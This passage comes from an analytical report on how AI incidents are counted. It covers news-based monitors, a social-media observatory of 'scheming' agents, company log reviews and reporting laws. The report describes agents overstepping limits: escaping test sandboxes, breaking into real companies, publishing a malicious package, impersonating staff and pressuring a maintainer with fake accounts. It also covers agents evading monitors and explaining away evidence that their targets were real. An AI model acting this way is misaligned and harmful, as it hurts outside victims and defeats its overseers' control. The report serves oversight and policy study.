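A rise in the yearly total is therefore very weak evidence about agents. It could come entirely from cheaper voice cloning, or from an editor having more time to read about voice cloning. OSWorld scores measure agents' skill at office software, while the total mostly counts other things, so comparing the two is misleading. McGregor advises people who use incident data to be specific about the type of incident. In his talk, he separates accidents from security breaches and deliberate misuse, and says of misuse that "we are approaching an infinity", presumably meaning more cases than human editors could list one by one.

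### Sorting the entries, and a second database

To make entries searchable, editors record who developed the AI system, who used it, who was harmed and which technology was involved, using both specific names and broad classes. Incident 1542 lists Yue, OpenClaw users, email account holders and users of AI agents in general as harmed parties, though only one person's inbox was affected. The classes help readers find similar cases, but counting them as victims would be misleading.

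Atherton and McGregor set a stricter test for the label "AI agent systems", reserving it for systems that took several consequential steps through tools or delegated permissions. They tell editors to ignore the word "agent" in marketing, which should keep the label from spreading just because companies rename their chatbots. The test also means that a search for the label can miss cases where the press didn't explain what the software did.

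No set of labels will remove all ambiguity. Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and two classification schemes that others had applied to them. They concluded that some kinds of incident are structurally ambiguous and that editors can't avoid uncertainty, so the process has to work even when facts are missing. The current guide has several rules for such cases. If a source reports only a statistical disparity, with no identifiable decision or victim, editors file it as an "issue", the database's term for something close to a hazard. If people dispute whether a video is AI-generated, the title has to attribute the claim to someone.

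Editors have to judge satire case by case. The database generally leaves out political satire made with AI, but it includes an altered photograph, reportedly shared by the White House, that made a protester appear to cry during her arrest. Atherton reasons that when an official institution spreads a manipulated image, it can plausibly erode public trust in evidence. Another editor could reasonably have treated the picture as crude political mockery and left it out.

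MIT maintains a timeline for which a language model classifies the database's reports, for instance by how badly an event affected national security. According to MIT, the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as much as two experts agree with each other. However, two experts may not agree very often, and the comparison covers only how to classify an incident, not whether it belongs in the database. MIT also warns that the reports are voluntary, which introduces some sampling bias.

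AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC), another human-edited collection, has a wider scope than the AI Incident Database. It can include disputes over products that have not yet harmed anyone and cases involving automation without AI, which the AI Incident Database would file as issues or reject. AIAAIC's total therefore can't serve as a second measurement of what the AI Incident Database counts. Adding the two totals would be worse, because both databases draw on public reporting and would tend to count well-known cases twice.

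The two also share a weakness. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes such databases as relying mostly on reports from the public, volunteers who enter the data and irregular donations. AIAAIC is one of five AI incident databases that CSET examined.

### What gets into the press, and who pays for the reading

The loss of Yue's emails is in the database because Yue works on AI safety at Meta and wrote about it publicly. An office worker who lost 200 emails to the same agent would probably have complained to a colleague, and no editor would have heard about it.

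Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English, and to underrepresent harm inside private organizations or to marginalized groups. They warn researchers not to treat a lack of entries as evidence that a country or industry has had no incidents.

Companies know far more than reporters about what their systems do, so their own reports would be a more direct source, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that schemes for reporting AI incidents were not yet widely adopted. McGregor blames the law for much of companies' reluctance to report incidents. A plaintiff's lawyer would want a frank internal record of harm, so the firms best able to explain a failure have good reason not to write it down. Many of them do keep user complaints and bug reports,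 which contain some of the same information but don't describe it as harm.

McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, where officials have decades of practice sharing reports of software flaws. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report incidents, but only the most serious or safety-critical ones.

The database therefore still depends on the press and on funding for the work of reading it. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget and rising costs. In November 2025, users downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times, and the hosting bill jumped the following month. McGregor doesn't think philanthropic grants suit routine maintenance and is looking for sponsors among companies that sell services in AI governance, risk and compliance. A one-year trial offers a few sponsors early access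 to the data and direct input into the database's development.

If money runs short, the count of new entries could fall while harm keeps rising, and a well-funded year with a second editor could produce a record total. Sponsorship from the compliance industry is a smaller worry, but companies that sell protection against AI risks benefit when the number of incidents goes up. McGregor announced the arrangement, and there is no sign that sponsors influence which incidents are included. It would still be sensible to leave that decision entirely to the editors.

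## Incident counts collected by software

In January 2026, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor picked up 435 AI incidents from the news. Its six-month average was 326 a month, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the AI Index chapter on the subject. That is nearly as many as the 362 incidents the AI Incident Database recorded for all of 2025. The gap is weak evidence of how much harm there was, because the database depends on people reading each article, while the OECD uses software to go through the news in many languages every day.

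### From the day's news to a published entry

The OECD gets its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same story into an "event". The monitor keeps only events with an AI-related tag, such as "generative AI", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". That leaves about 1,000 events a day.

Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. GPT-4o mini, a small model, filters out events whose summaries look irrelevant, and GPT-4o, a larger one, classifies the rest. The models repeat both steps on the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. For example, if the summary suggested an incident but two of the three articles describe only a possible harm, the event becomes a hazard.

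Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and adds details such as the country and the type of harm. To find duplicates, the software retrieves the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini judges whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the event becomes a new entry. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports behind the entries.

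In its description of the method, the OECD reports around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another. The total on the monitor's website grew from about 17,629 in mid-September 2026 to about 19,565 in early December, or roughly 25 a day, so 30 seems closer to the current pace.

### What the model labels, and why

A model labels each entry on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* and writes a short explanation of the label. One entry from December 2, 2026 concerns Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who advised people to keep two bank accounts after an AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The model labeled this a hazard. Its explanation was that the article was mainly about the advice and that nobody's bank account had been harmed yet.

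This is a reasonable reading of the article, but the entry's summary also says that the attack disrupted welfare and pension services, which sounds like actual harm. The label depends on what a journalist chose to write about. If the attack also has a separate entry, the count includes the same chain of events twice.

Of the 20 entries at the top of the feed that day, ten were hazards, and eight of those were warnings or forecasts. The hazards included Elon Musk's remarks that AI could lead to human extinction and a talk Greece's prime minister gave to students about fake videos. The figures of 435 and 326 exclude hazards, but the total of 19,565 includes them, so that total partly measures how often prominent people voice concerns about AI in public.

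Incident counts can also include unproven claims. The Dutch company Icecat sued OpenAI for €155 million, alleging that OpenAI had copied a product database to train ChatGPT. The model logged the lawsuit as an incident because of the alleged breach of intellectual property rights.

The monitor can count an old event again as a new one. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. The December 2 feed has an incident about Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which Anthropic had agreed to in 2025. The new entry mentions a Croatian author's work, so local coverage of the old story may have been enough to create it.

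Other entries combine several events. In September, the OECD monitor logged escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems as a single incident and listed its location as Israel, perhaps because an Israeli outlet ran the article.

### A falling share of AI news

The monitor's website carries a remark that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. In *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk in January, the OECD's team instead called the share stable, while the number of incidents was rising. The two statements may refer to different periods. The ratio is

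share = incidents ÷ all AI-related news events

The share of AI news that reports incidents helps test whether the incident count is rising because newspapers are publishing more about AI. If they published twice as much about AI of every kind, incident reports and other AI news would both double and the share would stay the same. A stable or falling share therefore suggests that much of the rise in incidents comes from the growth of AI news in general.

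The share of AI news that reports incidents can fall without AI becoming safer. The denominator includes news about product launches, stock prices and government plans, so a stock market boom in AI lowers the share even if just as many people are harmed. The denominator also doesn't measure how much people use AI. If incidents in the news double while use grows by half and AI news triples, the share falls by a third, although incidents per use rise by a third.

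Classifier errors can produce the same pattern. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 AI events in a day are real incidents, and that the models find all 10 but also wrongly accept 1% of the other 990. The monitor then records about 20 incidents, half of them false. If AI news doubles and the number of real incidents stays at 10, the false ones double too and the monitor records about 30. The count rises by 50% and the share of events recorded as incidents falls from 2% to 1.5%, with no change in harm. The OECD's repeated checks may keep the real error rate well below 1%, but its description of the method doesn't include the rate.

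*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) sorts the entries in the OECD's incident monitor into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. It finds that some themes account for a growing share of coverage, some for a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme with a shrinking share may still have more cases than before if the other themes grew faster.

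### When the measuring tool changes

In November 2024 the OECD switched from older machine-learning methods to language models, and it has been using them to relabel earlier entries. Until that work is finished, a chart from 2020 to 2026 combines results from two different tools. The line could rise or fall after the switch because the new classifier is more sensitive or stricter than the old one. Relabeling can also change past totals that people have already quoted.

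Incident counts also depend on how many news stories the software collects. An earlier OECD account describes a platform that covers 150,000 news sources and collects more than a million stories a day, while the current account gives 150,000 articles a day. One of these figures may be a mistake. If both are right, the monitor now draws on less than a sixth as many stories, and its counts before and after the change aren't comparable.

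Stanford HAI notes that the monitor and the AI Incident Database both show a sharp increase. Both rely heavily on the press, so more reporting on AI raises both counts, which weakens their agreement as evidence that incidents themselves are increasing. The AI Index still uses the human-edited AI Incident Database as its main source because its records are more stable.

### Sorting the human editors' entries by machine

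The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents already in the AI Incident Database, not to find new ones. The model reads the raw reports for each incident and assigns a type of risk, a cause, a risk tier under the EU AI Act, and a severity rating for each of ten kinds of harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the tool as a proof of concept. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* says it covers about 1,600 entries from the database. Any incident missing from the database is also missing from the tracker, so the tracker is not a separate count.

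MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of how well this works. Two people with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents independently, then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus, which MIT compared with the answers of eight models. For ratings on a scale, it used a measure called quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

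Each disagreement counts in proportion to the square of its size, so rating an incident 1 instead of 4 counts nine times as much as rating it 1 instead of 2. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

The two reviewers' agreement score was only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the EU risk tier. For severity, this means their squared disagreements were 69% as large as chance would produce. Several models did match the human level on severity, as MIT found, but that is therefore not very reassuring. The models also had a slightly easier target, because they were compared with a consensus reached after discussion, which should contain fewer individual mistakes than one reviewer's first answers.

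On the EU risk tier, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less often than they would have by chance. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five in place, Opus 4.6 reached the human level on every scheme, but MIT tuned and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave consistent answers 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time.

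Before this test, Booth (2026) used the tracker to break down the rise in incidents for TIME magazine, in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. Incidents involving people's interactions with AI, including delusions linked to chatbots, rose. Malicious use grew the most, to about eight times its 2022 level, mainly through scams and disinformation.

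An eightfold rise is probably too large for misclassification to explain. The fall in misinformation is less certain, because the model must choose one category per incident, and a fake political video could plausibly go under either misinformation or malicious use. MIT's test included only one misinformation incident, so it can't show how often the model confuses the two. MIT advises treating the tracker's trends as indicative and checking them with further analysis.

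### Screenshots of agents misbehaving

The Loss of Control Observatory looks for cases in users' posts on X, so it doesn't depend on journalists. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organization, runs it with funding from Britain's AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the method in *Scheming in the wild*. They argue that the press favors new, emotional or deadly events and is unlikely to cover an agent that lies about a coding task.

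The software searches X for posts that combine AI terms, such as model and company names, with words linked to scheming. The researchers define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what users or developers want. The software keeps only posts with an image or a link to a shared chat, since these may contain a transcript of what the AI did. After a first screening, it scores each remaining case out of 9 for the strength of the evidence. Cases that score at least 5 count as incidents once duplicates are merged.

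Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 incidents in 183,420 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026, or about one in 260. They found no catastrophic cases, but some incidents did real damage, as when coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important ones. The threshold is lower than the observatory's name might suggest, since an agent that openly ignores an instruction can qualify as "scheming-related". The evidence also varies in quality, because users can crop or alter screenshots but can't easily fake a link to a shared chat.

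The latest monthly figure is 306 incidents in July 2026, according to *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a short online news item. It says this is 93.67% more than in June, which works out at 158 incidents that month. It also gives a running total of 1,664 by August. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that most cases caused no significant harm, although the researchers saw a growing share with more severe deception.

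Comparing only June and July is a poor guide to the trend, because June may have been unusually quiet. Subtracting the 698 incidents up to March and the 464 in June and July from the total of 1,664 leaves 502. If the total stops at the end of July, April and May averaged about 250 incidents each, and July was only about a fifth higher. If the total includes part of August, the April and May figures were lower and the rise since then was steeper.

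### More misbehavior, more agents or more posts?

Several things can raise the observatory's count:

incidents counted = agents in use × cases per agent × chance that a user posts the case × chance that the search catches it

Only the second term describes how agents behave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested for one of the others, interest in the subject. Between the first and last month of their study, monthly incidents grew by a factor of 4.9, while posts discussing scheming grew by a factor of 1.7. The ratio of incidents to posts therefore grew by a factor of about 2.9, so greater interest doesn't seem to explain the whole rise.

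Growth in the use of agents could account for the 2.9-fold increase in cases. If 2.9 times as many agents were at work in March as in October, the number of cases per agent would not have changed. This is quite possible, given how quickly Codex users began to hand over very long tasks in Johnston and colleagues' data. Long tasks with broad permissions also give an agent more chances to do something its user didn't want, so growth in the number of users would understate the growth in those chances.

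A near doubling in one month is harder to attribute to new users. If agent use grew by 15% from June to July, and users became 30% more likely to post what they saw, cases per agent would still have risen by about 30%. But posting habits can change much faster than that, because one widely shared screenshot encourages others to post theirs. Adding a popular new product to the search terms, which include the names of AI models, would also raise the count at once.

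The people who post are also unusual. The researchers chose X partly because many of its users work with AI professionally or are interested in AI safety. An accountant whose agent ignores an instruction is less likely to recognize this as scheming and post a screenshot. The observatory's figures are good evidence that this behavior occurs outside laboratories, which was the main purpose of the study, but weaker evidence that it is becoming more common per agent.

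### Grading the evidence for AI-assisted attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers used AI, handles doubtful cases by grading them. By November 17, 2026 it had 289 attacks since January 2023. Its maintainers define three grades:

- Confirmed (146 attacks): the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI, with evidence such as recovered prompts.
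- Strong (110): a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces, such as code that looks as if a language model wrote it.
- Suspected (33): AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, secondhand or rests on the attacker's own claim.

This lets readers apply their own threshold. Counting only confirmed cases roughly halves the total. That count includes the fake video call at the engineering firm Arup's Hong Kong office in January 2024, but not the attempt to imitate the voice of Ferrari's chief executive that July.

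An AI company's own statement can be enough for an attack to count as "confirmed", even if no one else has checked it. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have two or more independent publishers. Companies also announce attacks in batches. Five of the 27 attacks listed for 2024 are by state-linked groups that used ChatGPT, and all five are dated February, when OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed them together.

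The yearly counts are 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 so far. The maintainers caution that these are counts of published reports, and more security firms now look for signs of AI. The share of attacks in which AI did some of the work itself, instead of only assisting a person, is more informative. It rose from none in 2024 to 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. More reporting of all kinds of attack would raise the counts without changing this share, although firms may be keener to report attacks that AI partly carried out itself.

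### Why the totals can't be added or ranked

| Monitor | Source | One entry is | Threshold | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | news in many languages | a group of articles about one happening | harm for an incident, plausible future harm for a hazard | language models |
| MIT | AI Incident Database | an entry that human editors created | the editors' own | a language model sorts entries; pilot test on ten |
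| Loss of Control Observatory | posts on X with images or chat links | one case of AI behavior, after merging duplicates | evidence score of at least 5 out of 9 | software scores cases; researchers examine some by hand |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | companies, security firms, governments and the press | one attack operation | AI use stated or credibly suspected | a grade for each attack; readers can send corrections |

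The OECD's software and the observatory count incidents in different units. When newspapers covered the observatory's July figures, which included more than 300 cases, the software logged the coverage as a single incident. In that entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), the model's explanation cites injury to people through cyberattacks and disruption of digital infrastructure, but the labels list only psychological harm and harm to the public interest. Neither the explanation nor the labels fit well with the observatory's statement that most of the cases did no significant harm.

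Adding the totals would count some events several times. For example, the incident involving Summer Yue's emails could appear in the MIT tracker, the OECD's monitor and, because Yue posted about it on X, the observatory's count. Some overlap is unavoidable because 31 of the attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents* are known only through an incident database.

Ranking the totals doesn't make sense either. The OECD's 435 incidents for January outnumber the observatory's 306 for July, but that doesn't make lawsuits and fake videos a bigger problem than disobedient agents. The observatory's total could fall a lot if it required a score of 7 instead of 5, or rise a lot if it also searched Reddit, even if agents behaved exactly the same.

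## Incidents reported by companies

Companies that build and test agents log what the agents do, so they can find incidents that no reporter or user saw. The largest count from such logs is in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios. Unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months.

### What the tens of thousands include

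In this count, an incident is any case in which a model did, or tried to do, something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Examples include getting around guardrails, trying to avoid monitors, hijacking websites and escaping from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). Some incidents happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave.

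Mills's sources knew of no real-world harm from most of the incidents, which leaves the number of harmful ones very uncertain. If the total were 30,000, "most" would be true whether none or 14,000 of them did harm. The investigations were still going on, and the sources expected the total to grow.

The number of incidents companies report depends heavily on how much testing they do. Mills reports that Anthropic and others conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one set of tests that the model could not solve without leaving the sandbox, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a company would record 1,500 attempts in 100,000 runs of such tests and 15,000 in a million. A developer that tests thoroughly can therefore report far more incidents than a careless one.

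Few of these incidents would qualify for the AI Incident Database, whose editors leave out errors that stay inside a test. The tens of thousands of incidents therefore don't show that the database's total of 362 for 2025 missed that many harmful events. But some of the incidents that had become public by then affected outsiders. OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website.

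### Four break-ins found in old logs

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Mills, hundreds of agents had coordinated on a message board to improve their performance on a cybersecurity test.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It published the results on July 30 and added a fourth incident in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

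All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

| Model | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and took user data | 4 |
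| Claude Mythos 5 | uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library; 15 real systems ran it | 1 |
| Internal research model | broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped after concluding that they were real | 1 |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | 1 |

The package was online for about an hour. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from it to get into that company's database.

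By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations affected in the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything. If Anthropic had not searched its logs, these incidents would probably never have been included in any public count.

A company can miss incidents even when it searches its own logs. The July review used AI agents to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. One run contained the January incident involving Opus 4.6.

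Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

That wording does not rule out milder cases, and at least one has since become public. According to a New York Times passage quoted by Willison (2026), it emerged in October that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. The department did not process them.

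### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as intended. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, and in their written reasoning the models often described the real systems as simulated. By September, the company thought it had relied too much on that reasoning. It now attributes the behavior to two alignment problems, the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real and their willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

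The most useful new evidence came from restarting the models partway through the recorded runs, sometimes after editing what they had seen. Opus 4.7 had recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

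The restarts also weakened one of the more hopeful findings in the July report. Anthropic had been cautiously optimistic because its newest model, the internal research model, stopped by itself. But when the company reran that model from earlier points, it continued the attack most of the time, so the original stop may have been luck. A single incident, like a single benchmark run, shows only one of several things the model might have done.

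Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 case. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

The faulty reasoning can also cause monitoring software to miss incidents. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real system was involved. A company that relies on such monitors could report fewer incidents just because its models' faulty reasoning is more convincing. The filters that ship with Claude Fable 5, however, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July.

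### Two tests run by outside evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents access to the open internet in its tests, whereas Anthropic's tests were supposed to be sealed off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters turned off, to learn what they could do if someone misused them. During one such test, from July 25 to 28, 2026, agents acted against real people and organizations without permission.

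Willison quotes the technical report, which counts 19 such actions across 122 attempts at two challenges. The attempts to do damage failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) describes the most severe case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

The AI Incident Database lists the whole episode as Incident 1633, with four reports, so the institute's 19 actions add one incident to the public total.

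Incident 1828 involved agents from Trajectory Labs, a company that builds safety tests and looks for weaknesses in leading models. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which Trajectory's agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff. The agents accessed no private data. The first event took place without Epoch AI's approval or any notice from Trajectory.

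According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch AI's live website for benchmark answers that did not exist. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they returned to the live one twice. The company also disclosed a gap in its supervision while a manager was on medical leave.

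So the agents were persistent partly because they had been instructed to be. It is still worrying that they posed as real employees, since nobody had told them to. The test provides little evidence of how often an agent would do this when given an ordinary office task.

The report doesn't name the models, which Trajectory identified as publicly available frontier models. Epoch AI had not verified which ones they were and did not want to blame the wrong developer. Readers therefore can't use the entry to compare how prone different companies' models are to this behavior.

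Epoch AI proposed that such tests require, at a minimum, informed consent beforehand, active monitoring during the test and full reporting afterward. Neely notes that no law made either organization publish, and argues that each had a strong reason to be open because it could expect the other to publish. This is plausible when the affected party knows what happened, but two organizations in Anthropic's first report had noticed nothing, so they could not have been expected to publish.

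On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy for deciding what to disclose, along with six detailed reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. The company selected these examples, so their number is not an estimate of how often such behavior occurs.

### What companies tell surveys and investors

Most organizations that have AI incidents use AI but don't develop it, and many of their incidents never reach the press. Researchers can use surveys to ask them about these incidents directly. In a survey by the AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organizations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. The AI Incident Database's total rose by about 55% between those years.

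The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the survey figure counts an organization once no matter how many incidents it had. Among organizations that reported any incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests a higher average per affected organization if the increase came from organizations that previously had one or two incidents, but a lower average if it came from those that had six or more.

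The second result is also based only on the 8% of organizations that reported incidents. If 500 organizations had taken part each year, that would be only 40 a year. A 20-point change between two groups of 40 is just within the range that chance could produce (about 21 points either way). With a few thousand respondents, the same change would be hard to attribute to chance.

The survey suggests that public databases miss most incidents. Of 100,000 organizations like those surveyed, about 8,000 would have had at least one incident in a year, which is 22 times the database's worldwide total for 2025. Managers may count events that the database's editors would reject, such as a chatbot failure that harmed no one. They may also leave out incidents that the editors would accept, because they don't know about them or don't want to admit them.

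Companies listed on a stock exchange also have to file reports for investors, and these contain very little about specific AI incidents. Researchers compared 307 incidents at 21 listed US companies with the companies' filings and could identify only four of them there, or 1.3%. This does not by itself show that the companies broke any rules. Securities law is about what matters to investors, and an incident can be serious for the person it harms but too small to affect a large company's value.

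### What the law requires

The reports that developers must file under California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act cover only serious incidents and are not normally public.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computing used in training. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The public will get only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027.

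Few incidents qualify because the law's definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, reports that California officials considered the Hugging Face breach below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

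In the EU, the duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. A voluntary code of practice gives deadlines for the first report, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

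- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about Hugging Face, according to GovAI. But the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with each other.

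According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, hacked companies and government testers, which suggests that the legal reporting requirements have important gaps. GovAI recommends extending the requirements to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the more serious cases, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Such protection addresses the fear of lawsuits that McGregor described.

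The case for including near misses is strong, because AISI's incident harmed nobody and still showed how far a model would go. But if every failed attempt to leave a sandbox counted, a regulator could receive tens of thousands of reports, most of them from tests designed to produce that behavior. A workable rule would have to be limited to cases in which a model reached outside systems or came close.

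### The records needed to find a cause

A public database entry rarely contains enough information to show why an agent did something. For example, Summer Yue's explanation that the email agent had lost its instruction is plausible, but checking it would require the exact text the model received just before it started deleting.

Finding a cause usually takes several kinds of record, and the recent cases show what each can settle.

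| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received, including emails and web pages | whether the agent had the relevant instruction, and whether an attacker had planted another |
| Actions, with times and results | what the agent did, and what evidence it had at each point |
| Tools and permissions | which systems the agent could read, change or delete |
| Harness and network settings | whether the test really was cut off from the internet |
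| The exact version of the model | whether it would do the same thing again |
| The model's written reasoning | what explanation it gave at the time |

Anthropic writes that its prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope or limit where Claude could search. Irregular, which built the tests, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that in the case with the matching company name, the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Both statements can be true, because giving a model an address doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere. But Anthropic's description suggests that the prompt was careless, while Irregular's suggests that the model disobeyed it, and an outsider would need the full text of the prompt to judge.

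Irregular adds that the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation. The open connection made the attacks possible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most runs under the same conditions did not lead to an attack.

The model's reasoning is the easiest record to misuse. Anthropic's July explanation relied heavily on it and had to be revised within six weeks. Testing the reasoning required a preserved copy of the model and enough of the original run to restart it partway through. A user with screenshots has neither.

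Outsiders' findings therefore depend on what the company gives them and which period they examine. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the Hugging Face attack without payment and focused mostly on the week from July 7 to 13. Its investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

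## Turning incident counts into rates

A yearly incident count is the product of three quantities, and only one of them is the risk per use:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × capture probability

The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55%, from 233 for 2024 to 362 for 2025. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise. The Poisson model, the usual starting point for counts, treats incidents as independent events. It puts the standard error of the difference between two counts at the square root of their sum, here √(233 + 362), or about 24. The difference is 129, more than five times as large. Incidents aren't fully independent, since one editor's search can add a cluster of entries. But even if entries always came in groups of four, the difference would still be about 2.6 standard errors.

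So at least one of the three quantities probably changed, but we can't tell which from the count. The table shows what the same 55% rise would mean for incidents per use under made-up changes in exposure and capture.

| Change in exposure | Capture falls 30% | Capture unchanged | Capture rises 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 20% | +85% | +29% | 0% |
| Doubled | +11% | −22% | −40% |
| Tripled | −26% | −48% | −60% |

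For example, if AI use doubled while the share of incidents captured fell by 30% because reporters lost interest in routine AI mistakes, the incident rate rose by 11%. Nobody has measured either quantity for AI as a whole.

### From an event to an entry

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* divides the capture of incidents into six stages, and an incident is counted only if it passes through all of them. The examples in the table are illustrative.

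| Stage | What has to happen | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | someone can notice the harm | a loan applicant who never learns that a faulty score raised the interest rate |
| Attribution | someone recognizes an AI failure | an agent's mistake that a manager blames on an employee |
| Recording | a record exists and survives | a harmful chat that the user deletes |
| Disclosure | the record reaches someone who reports it | a failure that a company settles privately |
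| Capture | the database picks up the report | a story that only a small local newspaper covers |
| Scope | the report fits the database's definition | slow damage with no specific event |

If a chatbot says something shocking to an American user, the exchange goes viral and the chatbot's maker publicly apologizes, the incident will pass every stage. The paper contrasts this with a credit-scoring model that penalizes applicants from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

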